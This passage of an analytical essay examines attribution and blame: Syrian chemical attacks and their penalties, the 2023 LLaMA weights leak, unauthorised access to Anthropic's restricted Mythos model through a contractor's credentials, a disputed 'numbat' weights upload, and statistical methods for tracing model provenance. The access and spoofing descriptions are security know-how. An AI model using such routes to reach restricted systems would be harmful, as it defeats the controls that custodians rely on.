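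The missile strikes also depended on attribution, but Western governments did not wait for an international verdict. In both 2017 and 2018 they relied on their own intelligence and struck within a week of the chemical attack. The IIT did not publish its finding on Douma until January 2023. A government deciding whether to use gas in 2018 therefore had to consider what Washington would conclude within days.

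### Why blame cost so little

The Syrian government gained a lot from using gas, though the gain is easy to miss if one looks only at the front line. Schneider and Lütkefend count 58 government chlorine attacks during the 2015 rebel offensive in Idlib, only three of them in contested areas. The government was losing the province, yet it sent scarce helicopters to gas villages several settlements behind the lines. Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that chlorine was part of a strategy of collective punishment, alongside sieges and barrel bombs, meant to make life outside government control unbearable.

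First responders in Eastern Ghouta counted more than 23,000 projectiles and 19 chlorine attacks, but residents told GPPi's interviewers that rumours of gas were everywhere and that people demonstrated between bombardments for a negotiated surrender. A member of Douma's negotiating committee said that after the attack of 7 April, fear of another one and the absence of any foreign deterrent increased the pressure to surrender. The interviewees all came from the opposition side and may overstate gas's role in a defeat with many causes. Still, if a ruler thinks gas can help him win a war that threatens his life, the prospect of losing votes in an international organisation will matter little to him.

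Using chlorine also limited the disgrace. It kills far fewer people than sarin. GPPi attributes 188 direct deaths and more than 5,000 injuries to it. Its symptoms resemble those of other injuries, and anyone can buy it. This made each attack less likely to get international news coverage and easier to dispute when it did. About two-thirds of the attacks with a known time took place after dark, when helicopters flew only 24% of their missions. Darkness hides an aircraft, but night air also keeps gas close to the ground, so the timing does not prove that the crews were hiding.

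In other ways, government forces hid very little. They used near-identical cylinders at dozens of sites and flew helicopters, which only their side had. Terror works only if the victims know who is doing it and what would make it stop. One resident near Kafr Zita told the Syrian Network for Human Rights that the government bombed his area with poison gas whenever the rebels advanced. The government needed to be able to deny the attacks in New York and The Hague, but in Kafr Zita it didn't need deniability and may have been better off without it.

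### What being named brought

Several bodies imposed the penalties over about nine years, and some remained in place after the government fell to a rebel offensive in December 2024.

| Consequence | When, and by what vote | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council sanctions | 28 February 2017: nine for, three against, three abstaining; Russia and China vetoed | Never adopted |
| American and European sanctions | The US listed 18 officials in January 2017 and 271 staff of the weapons research centre that April; the EU listed the centre and five Syrians in January 2019 | General economic sanctions on Syria ended in 2025; measures against Assad and his circle stayed |
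| A UN body to prepare files for prosecutors | 21 December 2016: 105 for, 15 against, 52 abstaining in the General Assembly | Still assisting national courts |
| Loss of OPCW voting rights | 21 April 2021: 87 for, 15 against, 34 abstaining | Restored on 9 July 2026 |
| French arrest warrants | November 2023, for Assad and three others | A new warrant replaced Assad's; one of the other three men is in custody |

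The suspension in The Hague was the OPCW's strongest collective response. In July 2020 its 41-member Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Syria did not comply, and nine months later 46 states proposed that the full membership suspend its rights. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that Syria then lost its rights to vote, stand for election and hold office, the first such suspension since the organisation began work in 1997. Syria kept all its duties under the Convention.

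The OPCW prefers to decide such matters by consensus but can use a two-thirds majority, according to the news site Syria Direct. The motion to suspend Syria's voting rights won 85% of the votes cast for or against. The 87 states in favour made up only 45% of the OPCW's 193 members, because 34 abstained and another 57 did not vote. The figure of 57 comes from FDD (2021), a Washington think tank that wanted a harder line. Russia, China and Iran were among the opponents, according to Agence Europe's *EU welcomes suspension of Damascus' voting rights in OPCW*.

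This came three years after Douma, so it cannot have changed how the government fought. It also did not keep Assad isolated for long. In May 2023 the Arab League readmitted Syria, less than four months after the IIT had blamed its air force for Douma, and Assad attended the League's summit in Jeddah. The League's members were the governments whose acceptance he most needed, and they readmitted Syria knowing what the IIT had found.

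The suspension had more effect on the people who overthrew Assad. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, by consensus according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), a report from the Syrian state news agency. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) describes the decision as a reward for cooperation. Assad's government had declared 26 chemical weapons locations, while the OPCW suspected about 100 more. In May 2026 the organisation announced that inspectors visiting undeclared sites had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Inspectors can now interview witnesses and have a permanent presence in the country, as The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports.

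The new rulers had no reason to defend Assad's denials and strong reasons to show that they were different. Regaining the vote was one of several rewards, and probably a small one, since the United States had announced the day before that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. It is hard to say how much the stigma itself contributed.

The criminal cases concern individuals rather than the state. France opened an investigation in 2021 after a complaint from a French-Syrian woman and a Syrian press freedom group. According to the Times of Israel's *France charges Syrian ex-general over chemical weapons attacks* (2026), French judges issued warrants in November 2023 for Assad, his brother Maher, and the generals Bassam al-Hassan and Ghassan Abbas. The article also reports that France's highest court annulled Assad's warrant in July 2025 because he was a sitting president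 when the judges issued it, and that other judges soon signed a new one. By October 2025, according to Euronews' Arabic service (2025), French warrants covered 17 former officials in four cases, one of which was about the chemical attacks of August 2013.

On 3 December 2026 French prosecutors charged al-Hassan with complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes over those attacks. Lebanon had extradited him the day before. He had been the link between the presidency and the research centre that developed the weapons. He has not commented publicly, and no court has yet tried the charges. Assad lives in Moscow, and a Damascus court sentenced him to death in his absence in August 2026. Altawell (2026), in *Syrian court sentences Assad, his brother to death in absentia*, lists the convictions as murder, torture, arbitrary detention and crimes against humanity, and does not mention a count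 for using gas.

### Did it deter anyone else?

Penalties that came too late to restrain Assad might still deter other rulers, who can see what happened to him. There is much less evidence about this, because governments that consider using gas and decide against it seldom say so.

The known cases since Syria was named are not encouraging. North Korean agents probably organised the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the ruler's half-brother, with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport in February 2017, six months after the UN-OPCW inquiry first named Syria. The Salisbury poisoning came a year later. The United States has since accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops, and Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in 2024. All of these governments deny the accusations. Roughly 190 other states used no chemical weapons, but most of them would not have used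 any anyway, so the effect of naming Syria can't be measured from either group.

Until late 2024, an observer would have seen the Syrian government use gas for years, win most of its war, lose its voting rights at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague and return to the Arab League. The observer would also have seen American missiles hit Syria within three days of a sarin attack that killed scores of people. A ruler with a strong ally could sensibly have concluded that it was best to avoid sarin and keep each attack small.

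Al-Hassan's arrest offers a different lesson, more for officials than for rulers, which is that a warrant against an adviser may outlast his government. But the arrest came 13 years after the attacks, and at the 10% discount rate used earlier, a penalty that far away deters only 29% as much as an immediate one. An officer who expects his side to lose soon would expect a shorter delay, which makes the threat much stronger. No one has yet shown that an officer refused an order because of the French cases.

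### Iraq, which everybody knew about

Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian troops from 1983 and later the nerve agent tabun. A UN team confirmed both in March 1984. The Security Council issued a statement condemning the use of chemical weapons without naming Iraq. That November, the United States restored full diplomatic relations with Baghdad, which had been broken off in 1967. The Council first named Iraq in 1986, in another statement, but imposed no sanctions. After the attack on Halabja in March 1988, which killed thousands, the Council passed a resolution calling on both sides to refrain from using chemical weapons.

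Identifying Iraq as the attacker was hardly an obstacle, since UN experts had collected the evidence on the battlefield. But Iraq's important partners did not want Iran to win. At a conference in Paris in January 1989, 149 states issued a declaration that reaffirmed the ban on using poison gas but did not mention Iraq.

By July 1988 Iraq no longer denied using chemical weapons. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, acknowledged it that month and said that Iran had used them first. Assad never made a comparable admission.

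### Salisbury, where denial failed

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Scientists at a British government laboratory identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union. Eight days after the attack the prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that Russia was very probably responsible, and two days later she expelled 23 Russian diplomats. On 26 March the United States expelled 60 more in a joint response by over twenty countries, which removed about 150 Russian officials in all.

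Russia denied everything and could have vetoed any Security Council measure, but it could not veto the expulsions, because each government can expel diplomats on its own authority. Britain's allies expelled Russian diplomats before the OPCW confirmed the identity of the poison in April. The OPCW did not say who had made or used it. In September, Britain charged two men who had travelled under the names Petrov and Boshirov. They said on Russian television that they had come to see the cathedral.

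Unlike investigators in Syria, Britain had police control of the scene, airport and street cameras, a poison with few possible makers, and allies who trusted its intelligence. With these advantages, attribution led to a coordinated penalty in about three weeks.

The penalty was still modest, and it may not have restrained Russia for long. In August 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia, and laboratories in several countries found a Novichok agent in his body. Western governments blamed the Russian state, which again denied it. But Navalny was a Russian poisoned in Russia, so the expulsions after Salisbury may still have deterred the government from such attacks in Britain, though not from using nerve agents altogether.

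### What is a denial worth?

Price reads the Syrian denials as a tribute to the taboo. Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie made a similar point in a 1986 article on the study of international organisation. They argued that a violation does not refute a norm the way a contrary observation refutes a law of physics. Drunk drivers, for example, do not disprove the rule against drunk driving.

The Syrian record supports this as far as the rule is concerned. When the OPCW suspended Syria, Syria's representative called the decision a show of support for terrorists, according to Al Bawaba's *Why is Syria Condemning The OPCW?* (2021). One delegate later told the Security Council that the decision had damaged the OPCW's credibility, according to the United Nations record. These speakers attacked the evidence, the procedure and the accusers' motives, but did not claim that a government may gas rebels.

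A sceptic would say this is why denial works so well. A government can praise the rule and continue its helicopter attacks while an ally with a veto disputes the facts. Schneider and Lütkefend write that Assad did not merely get away with using chemical weapons but succeeded in using them for strategic ends. On this view, the norm survives because violators no longer suffer any consequences.

Both sides expect the violator to deny, so the denial itself cannot settle the matter. Their expectations differ on some other points.

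If the norm still has some influence, a violator should avoid the most shocking and recognisable breaches to keep its denial believable. Syria did mostly replace sarin with chlorine, but the timing points to the threat of American missiles as much as to shame. It did not vary the cylinders, though it could have done so if it had worried about the opinion of chemists in The Hague.

A second test is whether states that accept the rule and have no stake in the conflict condemn a violator once the evidence is good. They should do so if denial is merely a way of acknowledging the norm. In 2021, after two IIT reports, 91 members of the OPCW abstained or did not vote. Some may have missed the meeting for routine reasons, but the result is still closer to what the sceptic would expect.

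The comparison with Iraq supports Price's reading. Iraq admitted to using gas in 1988 and suffered little for it. Twenty-five years later Assad's government, which had much more to fear, thought it necessary to deny using gas, join the Convention and surrender a large arsenal. That is hard to explain unless an open admission had come to carry more serious consequences. If a future user of gas stopped denying it and argued that circumstances had justified it, as Iraq did, Price's reading would be hard to defend.

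The last test is what happens when a violator loses its protector. If the stigma had faded, the loss should change nothing, because nobody would still be pursuing the case. If only the protector's backing had prevented punishment, punishment should follow once that backing ends. The French warrants of November 2023 allow something close to a controlled comparison, because the judges accused Assad and al-Hassan over the same attacks in the same month. Assad fled to Russia, which has not given him up. Al-Hassan went to Lebanon, where, according to an investigation by the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR, he stayed under an arrangement involving US authorities because he seemed willing to provide information. That protection did not last. France asked for him to be handed over in October 2026, the Lebanese police arrested him on 18 November, and by 3 December he was in custody in Paris.

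## How did Meta's LLaMA weights leak in 2023, and who was blamed?

People outside Meta know the person who leaked its LLaMA model in March 2023 only by a pseudonym, and critics mostly blamed the company. In the Syrian case, by contrast, investigators eventually named the air force, and judges named individual officers.

### A model for approved researchers

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. The company said that the version with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on many standard tests. OpenAI and Google let outsiders use their best models only through the companies' own servers. Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it was "publicly releasing" the model, but it gave the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, such as academics, civil society groups and industry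 laboratories. The licence ruled out commercial use. Meta said it had set these limits to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

Applicants for the weights of Meta's *LLaMA* filled in a Google form. According to the instructions published with the code, successful applicants received an email with a signed URL, a private web address that lets anyone who has it download the files. They pasted the address into a short script, which downloaded the weights. Each applicant then had a complete copy, and Meta depended on the licence and on their good faith. It is unclear how carefully Meta checked applicants. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* (2023) cites numerous Reddit comments saying that the company gave access without asking much, but these are hearsay.

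### The torrent and the copies

About a week after the announcement, someone calling themselves "llamanon" posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board notorious for hate speech. They used a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to the evening of 2 March, Indian time, in a thread where users tried out chatbots for role-playing.

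Someone soon filed a joke pull request (a proposal to change a project's files) on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, suggesting that Meta add the torrent link beside the application form to "save bandwidth". A second pull request offered a link to another set of weights.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), said he started downloading the torrent but got impatient because it was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working download link, which he took to be the one Facebook had sent to the leaker. He said he used it to download the weights directly from Facebook's servers and was experimenting with them within about half an hour.

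Presser told everyone about the link, and Facebook shut it off within two hours. At about two in the morning, he spent 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, then pointed his own download script at the copy. His announcement got more than 140,000 views, and he assumes that thousands of people obtained the model this way.

Other people put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and within weeks the programmer Simon Willison had the 13-billion-parameter version running on a laptop. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones, told The Verge that they matched.

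Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the source of the leak. In a statement that Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* also carried, it said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it stood by its release strategy. Meta had quickly disabled the link, but it could not shut down the torrent. Some early reports claimed that Meta was doing nothing, which Analytics India Magazine inferred because the torrent still worked.

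Meta also used copyright law to ask websites to remove copies. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, publicised an early request to GitHub and cautioned users against uploading the weights. On 20 March, Meta (2023) complained to GitHub through a contractor about Presser's script. GitHub applied the complaint to 403 repositories, Presser's original and 402 copies. It is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, and Plagiarism Today's *Llama Drama* summarises a Business Insider report that Meta was arguing against copyright for everyone else. GitHub acted anyway, and it did not need to know who llamanon was. This restraint by refusal made the weights somewhat harder to find, though anyone who wanted them could still use the torrent.

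### Did the files identify the leaker?

Analytics India Magazine reported, without giving a source, that the leaker had made a serious mistake by including a "unique identifier code" that Meta had put in the model to track down leakers. Presser wrote on the page that accompanied his script, shawwn's *llama-dl*, that the leaker had accidentally included their own unique download link. This account fits Meta's own instructions better. If it is right, the identifier was a line of text in a script next to the weights, and its main purpose was to deliver the files. Anyone could have deleted it, unlike a watermark hidden in the weights.

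The weights might also have carried a watermark identifying the recipient. If Di Ferrante's comparison was exact, and his official copy had been issued to someone other than the leaker, then the weights had no such mark. The Verge does not explain how he made the comparison. Presser found that his files were identical to those in the torrent, but he had downloaded them with the leaker's own link, so the match does not show whether each applicant's copy was marked.

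Presser thought Meta could trace the leaker from the link in the torrent, because he supposed that the company generated a separate link for each applicant. His guess is plausible, but Meta does not seem to have confirmed it. Some people had speculated that the leaker was an employee, but Presser doubted this because Meta was sending links to outsiders.

Within days of the leak, people outside Meta knew that the files were real and came from Meta. The link would have been a good start on finding out who released them, but not proof. Even a perfect match would have led only to an application form, and the applicant might have given a false name, passed the link to a friend or had their email hacked.

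No one seems to have been publicly identified as the leaker, and there is no known lawsuit or prosecution. Meta may have found the person and dealt with the matter privately, for example by complaining to the person's employer. A private penalty might stop the leaker from doing it again, but it does little to deter others, who never hear about it.

If Meta did know who leaked the weights, it had reasons to say nothing. Naming an approved researcher would have drawn attention to its approval process, and prosecuting one would have looked bad for a company that advertised its commitment to open science. Presser made a similar argument about people who used the link, writing that Facebook would risk its reputation in machine learning by pursuing them for using what it called open source. The chance of public blame, p in the earlier inequality, therefore depends on both the quality of the custodian's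 evidence and its willingness to publish what it finds.

### Blame for the custodian

Much of the criticism in the press concerned Meta's decision to hand out the weights. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing and called open-sourcing the models "a terrible idea". In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Meta's competitor Anthropic, wrote of a race to the bottom and said Facebook was using open access to distinguish itself.

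Stella Biderman came closer to criticising the leaker, even though she directed EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its own models openly. She told The Verge that people should respect good-faith attempts to share technology, and that failing to do so would make it harder for others to release things.

On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company "should have known" that LLaMA would spread widely (U.S. Senate, 2023). They complained that Meta had apparently done no meaningful risk assessment and had built in few safeguards. They wrote that LLaMA produced a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to write. Senator Hawley's office (2023) added in a press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, that the company's vetting appeared to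 have been minimal.

The senators asked nine questions, some with several parts. They wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them, and what it had learned. They did not ask who had leaked the model or whether Meta had tried to find out.

They also put the word "leak" in quotation marks, and noted that Meta had described the release as a leak while its chief AI scientist called open models key to its commercial success. They were implying that Meta had not much minded. They offered no evidence for this beyond the commercial motive, and Meta's takedown requests are some evidence against it. But Meta could not easily disprove it while the leaker was unknown. Uncertainty about the culprit helped the main suspect in Syria, whereas here it left Meta open to the suspicion that it had wanted the release.

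Blaming Meta was still reasonable. It had chosen to send complete copies of the weights to many people and could decide differently next time, so criticizing it was more useful than criticizing a leaker nobody could find. The senators also had some power over Meta, since it was already under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

But the blame did not make Meta more guarded. Fortune (2023) reported soon after the leak that the company would not give up its open research practice. According to VentureBeat, Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a staff meeting. On 18 July Meta announced Llama 2, and this time anyone who accepted the licence, including most businesses, could apply to download the weights. It is unclear whether the leak hastened that decision. A company that gives its weights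 to nearly everyone has little left to leak, so critics can no longer accuse it of carelessness and have to argue that the release itself was wrong.

Many people disagreed with that argument. VentureBeat quoted several who criticized the senators instead, including Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was working on an open copy of LLaMA, and Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who saw a veiled threat to open-source AI.

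### Was there a norm to break?

Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that AI had neither legislation nor "strong community norms about acceptable practice", and that there should be some. He did not consider the release of LLaMA an unacceptable risk, since the model was less capable than the largest closed models. He also noted that a laboratory backed by the United Arab Emirates government had published a better model, so holding LLaMA back would have made little difference.

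Other evidence supports Manning's description. Meta's announcement had called on researchers, companies and policymakers to work together on "clear guidelines". According to Vice, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public, so people had no earlier case to guide their reaction.

The leaker probably broke a promise. Meta shared the weights under a licence and on the understanding that recipients would not pass them on, and Biderman's objection is to abusing that sort of trust. But like breaking a journal's embargo, this would be wrong even if the model were harmless. Objecting to a broken promise is very different from sharing a belief that nobody should make such weights public.

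On his page, Presser addressed a question that critics of open AI often ask, whether he would want random people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements. He answered, "No, but we're not there yet." So he accepted that some models might be too dangerous to share but thought LLaMA was well short of that point. He pointed to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, and said that the full version had caused no widespread harm. The Verge quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had made a similar point, that nobody seemed to have documented the predicted wave of malicious use.

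Some harm followed the leak. In an article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, Daniel Siegel describes 4chan users who within two weeks had altered LLaMA to produce antisemitic conspiracy theories and had built chatbots that mocked minorities. They made some of the chatbots with Character.AI, a public service, so those did not depend on the leak. Siegel worries most about what such users will do with later models.

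4chan users welcomed the leak, according to Analytics India Magazine. A leaker who cared about that audience gained its approval under a name that couldn't be traced to them. In the inequality, the leaker's scruples c were probably close to zero or negative, and the loss S from public disgrace was small because few people thought that releasing weights was disgraceful.

LLaMA is therefore a poor test of whether stigma fails when the source is hidden. The leaker may well have wanted to hide, since an academic could lose a job or be sued for breaking an agreement with Meta. But the same penalties would have applied to leaking any confidential file.

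### Who held back

Some people in public view did act with restraint. On 13 March a team at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. The team published its training data and recipe and put a demonstration online. It withheld the weights, and *Alpaca* (2023), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), explains that the team had asked Meta for guidance on releasing them. By then anyone could download the original LLaMA from the torrent.

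Stanford later published Alpaca's weights as a "diff", according to the European Open Source AI Index. The diff contained only the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, so users needed the original weights to reconstruct the model. This respected Meta's terms but could do little to keep Alpaca from people who already had the leaked files.

There are smaller examples. In April, Justine (2023), a developer of llama.cpp, a popular program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers, told new users to request access from Meta. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used 4chan, turned LLaMA into a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that he pointed out that his copy was a legitimate download. He evidently wanted to separate himself from the leak, even if the chatbot didn't embarrass him.

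*Runaway LLaMA* complains that bad actors will use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers obey the rules. The evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion that people obey the rules because they can be identified.

Presser is the exception. He signed his page with his real name and told users he would stake his "personal reputation" on the safety of his download link. He expected the people whose opinion he valued to thank him, and many did. He is also the only individual Meta is publicly known to have tried to penalize, since its complaint to GitHub asked for action against the account holder. The penalty can't have been severe, because the transcript of his interview with The Verge was still on his GitHub account in June 2024. Stanford's team would have lost more by offending Meta, because it needed permission to use the company's models.

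The other difficulty is that people who privately decide not to leak leave no evidence of that decision. Meta sent links to an unknown number of researchers, a figure the senators asked about. Each could have posted the weights anonymously, and apparently almost all chose not to. Some may have feared that Meta would trace the link, and others may have kept their word.

### Breaches since 2023

Weights have leaked since then. In January 2024, for example, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Two widely reported incidents at Anthropic in 2026 did not make any weights public, though they are sometimes described as model leaks.

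On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included internal source code in a release of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The code does not let anyone run the Claude model itself. Anthropic blamed "human error, not a security breach" and asked GitHub to remove copies. Nobody had to look for a culprit, since the company had published the code itself and admitted it. Despite the quick admission, a rumour spread online that Anthropic had staged the leak as an April Fools' prank. Thompson (2026), in *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code*, checked the claim with the company and found it false. As with LLaMA, some people suspected the custodian of having wanted the leak.

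The other incident involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. Bloomberg reported in April that members of a private group on the chat service Discord had been using it since the day it was announced. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they relied on the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor and on information from an earlier data leak at the company Mercor. They reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

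The group could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, had no copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. Anthropic also had a much better chance of finding the people involved, because they had used an identifiable contractor's credentials. David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, was less interested in who they were. He said in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that a breach "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the 40 or so companies with access could probably use the model.

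## Can published weights be traced to their origin and to the person who released them?

A file of weights usually contains good evidence of which model it is but much weaker evidence of who uploaded it, as the LLaMA leak showed. To trace a file fully, investigators have to establish that it is genuine, identify the model it descends from, and find whoever put it online. Each task needs its own methods, and success at one may not help with the others.

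### Is the file genuine?

Around 1 November 2026, an account called burner22 began uploading 7.72 terabytes of files, in 772 pieces, to Hugging Face. burner22 presents them in *numbat* as a checkpoint (a snapshot saved partway through training) of Anthropic's next model in the class of Claude Mythos. The model supposedly has about 14 trillion parameters (weights). burner22 won't explain how they got the files and asks readers not to write to ask for the source.

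burner22 does give reasons to believe the claim. When Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code in March, readers found a comment about removing a section "when we launch numbat". The model's design is roughly what people would expect from Anthropic, the numbers obey the rules of their compressed format, and the file sizes agree with the index.

A careful forger could have offered all of this. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) covered the Claude Code leak on 31 March, so anyone could have learned the codename seven months before the upload. A forger would choose a plausible design, and a program that writes fake weights can make them consistent. Suppose a reader gives the upload a 5% chance of being real, and thinks a real leaker would offer reasons like these 90% of the time and a forger 80%. These reasons should then raise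 the reader's estimate only to about 5.6%.

The size of the upload is no better as evidence. Hugging Face displays 6.8 trillion parameters, about half of what burner22 claims, but the storage format could explain the difference. According to burner22, the weights are stored at about four and a half bits each, so nearly two fit in a byte, and a site that counts bytes would show about half the true number. The total of 7.72 terabytes also fits 14 trillion weights at that size.

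But someone could produce such totals without having a model. According to *leviathan-19t*, a demonstration on the same site, Hugging Face adds up the sizes declared at the start of each file and never reads the data that follows. The demonstration shows 19 trillion parameters but contains nothing. An earlier one, *vacuum-16t*, declares 8.25 terabytes, but its maker sent less than a megabyte because the upload system doesn't resend repeated data. It still used up 8.25 terabytes of the maker's storage allowance.

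A better test is to run the model and see whether it predicts text well. This is expensive for numbat, since burner22 says that just holding the weights takes about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The files also supposedly come from step 1,830,000 of a run of about 1.96 million, before Anthropic had trained the model to answer questions, so testers could not use the easiest comparison, which is whether it replies like Claude. Both obstacles would be expected with a real checkpoint, but they would also help a forger avoid detection.

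Some users called the files fake. On 3 November, 新智元's *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, announced in its headline that an Anthropic model had leaked, but said further down that nobody had independently verified the weights. No test published since then seems to have settled whether the files are genuine. Anthropic could compare them with its own, but if it denied that they were its model, it could not prove this to outsiders without showing them its real weights.

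If the files are fake, the headline blamed Anthropic for a leak that never happened. Lando accepts that this kind of mistake weakens deterrence. One false report will hardly change how Anthropic guards its models, but anyone can stage another fake leak for little more than the cost of storing the files.

Checking a model is easier when testers can query both it and the original. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin send the same prompts many times to a reference model and to an online service that claims to run it, then check whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that did not match those from Meta's published weights. Some of the differences may come from compression rather than deceit. 新智元's *Anthropic亲手终结「套壳AI」！17秒扒下假模型头套，验身速度快5000倍* (2026) reports that Anthropic now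 has a check of this kind that takes 17 seconds. It is meant for customers who pay a reseller for a top model and may be getting a smaller one.

### Which model does it descend from?

Two companies that train models from scratch start from different random numbers, so the finished weights at any one position in the two files should be unrelated. If a company instead trains somebody else's finished model further, most of the weights change only slightly.

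Investigators can therefore line up two files of the same shape and calculate the correlation between them. For a million pairs of unrelated numbers, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.001 in either direction, so even 0.05 would be fifty times the typical chance value. But similar training can leave similar patterns in unrelated models, so a test has to allow for some correlation between them.

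*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2025) gets around the problem by shuffling the units inside one of the two neural networks. These units have no natural order, so anyone can rearrange them, with their connections, without changing what the model does. If two models are unrelated, a shuffled version of one should resemble the other about as much as the original does. The test makes many shuffled versions and checks whether the original pair is more alike than every shuffled pair. With 99 shuffles, this happens to unrelated models only 1 time in 100.

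Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked after one of the models had been trained much further. An error rate of 1 in 100 is too high for a serious accusation, but 9,999 shuffles would lower it to 1 in 10,000, assuming nobody has tried to disguise the model. Zhu and colleagues offer another test for models that somebody may have disguised. It compares the models' internal activity but does not give an exact error rate.

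Some of the random numbers a model starts with can also survive training. According to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, the former OpenAI researcher Will Depue looked for them in models from four Chinese companies to find out whether the companies had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. The surviving numbers belong mostly to rare words and symbols that never came up in training. A common program generates the starting numbers from a short "seed", but where each number lands depends on how many computing units the chip has. Anyone who recovers the seed can regenerate the numbers on different chips and see which chip's output matches the surviving numbers in the file.

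A Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights that the investigators picked from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It nearly reproduced another 16, and training had partly changed the other 8. The H100, an older Nvidia chip, reproduced none of these rows but did reproduce all 57,344 surviving values in the earlier DeepSeek-V3.

The investigators also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, and it was right every time. With so few trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. An AMD chip can also be set up to imitate the Blackwell pattern, though Depue's team ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. The method can identify the type of chip that produced the starting weights, but not who owned the chips, where they were, or whether the rest of the training ran on them.

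The same leftovers could help show that one model descends from another, since a copy would inherit them. But developers often use the same default seeds, such as 42, so two unrelated models could start from identical numbers if they used identical chips. Investigators would then have to look at the weights that training had changed.

The order of the training data can help show whether one model derives from another, even when the suspect model's weights are unavailable. Developers shuffle their training data, and models tend to memorize data from late in training slightly better than data from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, check whether a suspect model's memorization follows the order of the original model's training data. An independently trained model should not show this pattern, because the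 order is random. In tests on more than 40 modified versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the probability of such a good match by chance was around 1 in 100 million or lower in all but six cases.

All these tests identify an ancestor model, but its developer may not be the party that lost control of the file. A model can have several ancestors. Similarity alone doesn't show which of two models came first, so investigators need release dates or training records to establish the order.

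### Pangu and its unnamed accuser

In a leak, the origin of the weights is often clear but the uploader is unknown. Huawei, by contrast, published its 72-billion-parameter model Pangu Pro MoE under its own name on 30 June 2025, and the dispute was over the model's origin. Within days, an account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B.

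The two models have different shapes, so HonestAGI could not compare their weights one by one. The paper measured how widely certain weights in each layer spread around their average, which gave a few dozen numbers for each model. The numbers for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, and the paper treated this as proof that one model was derived from the other.

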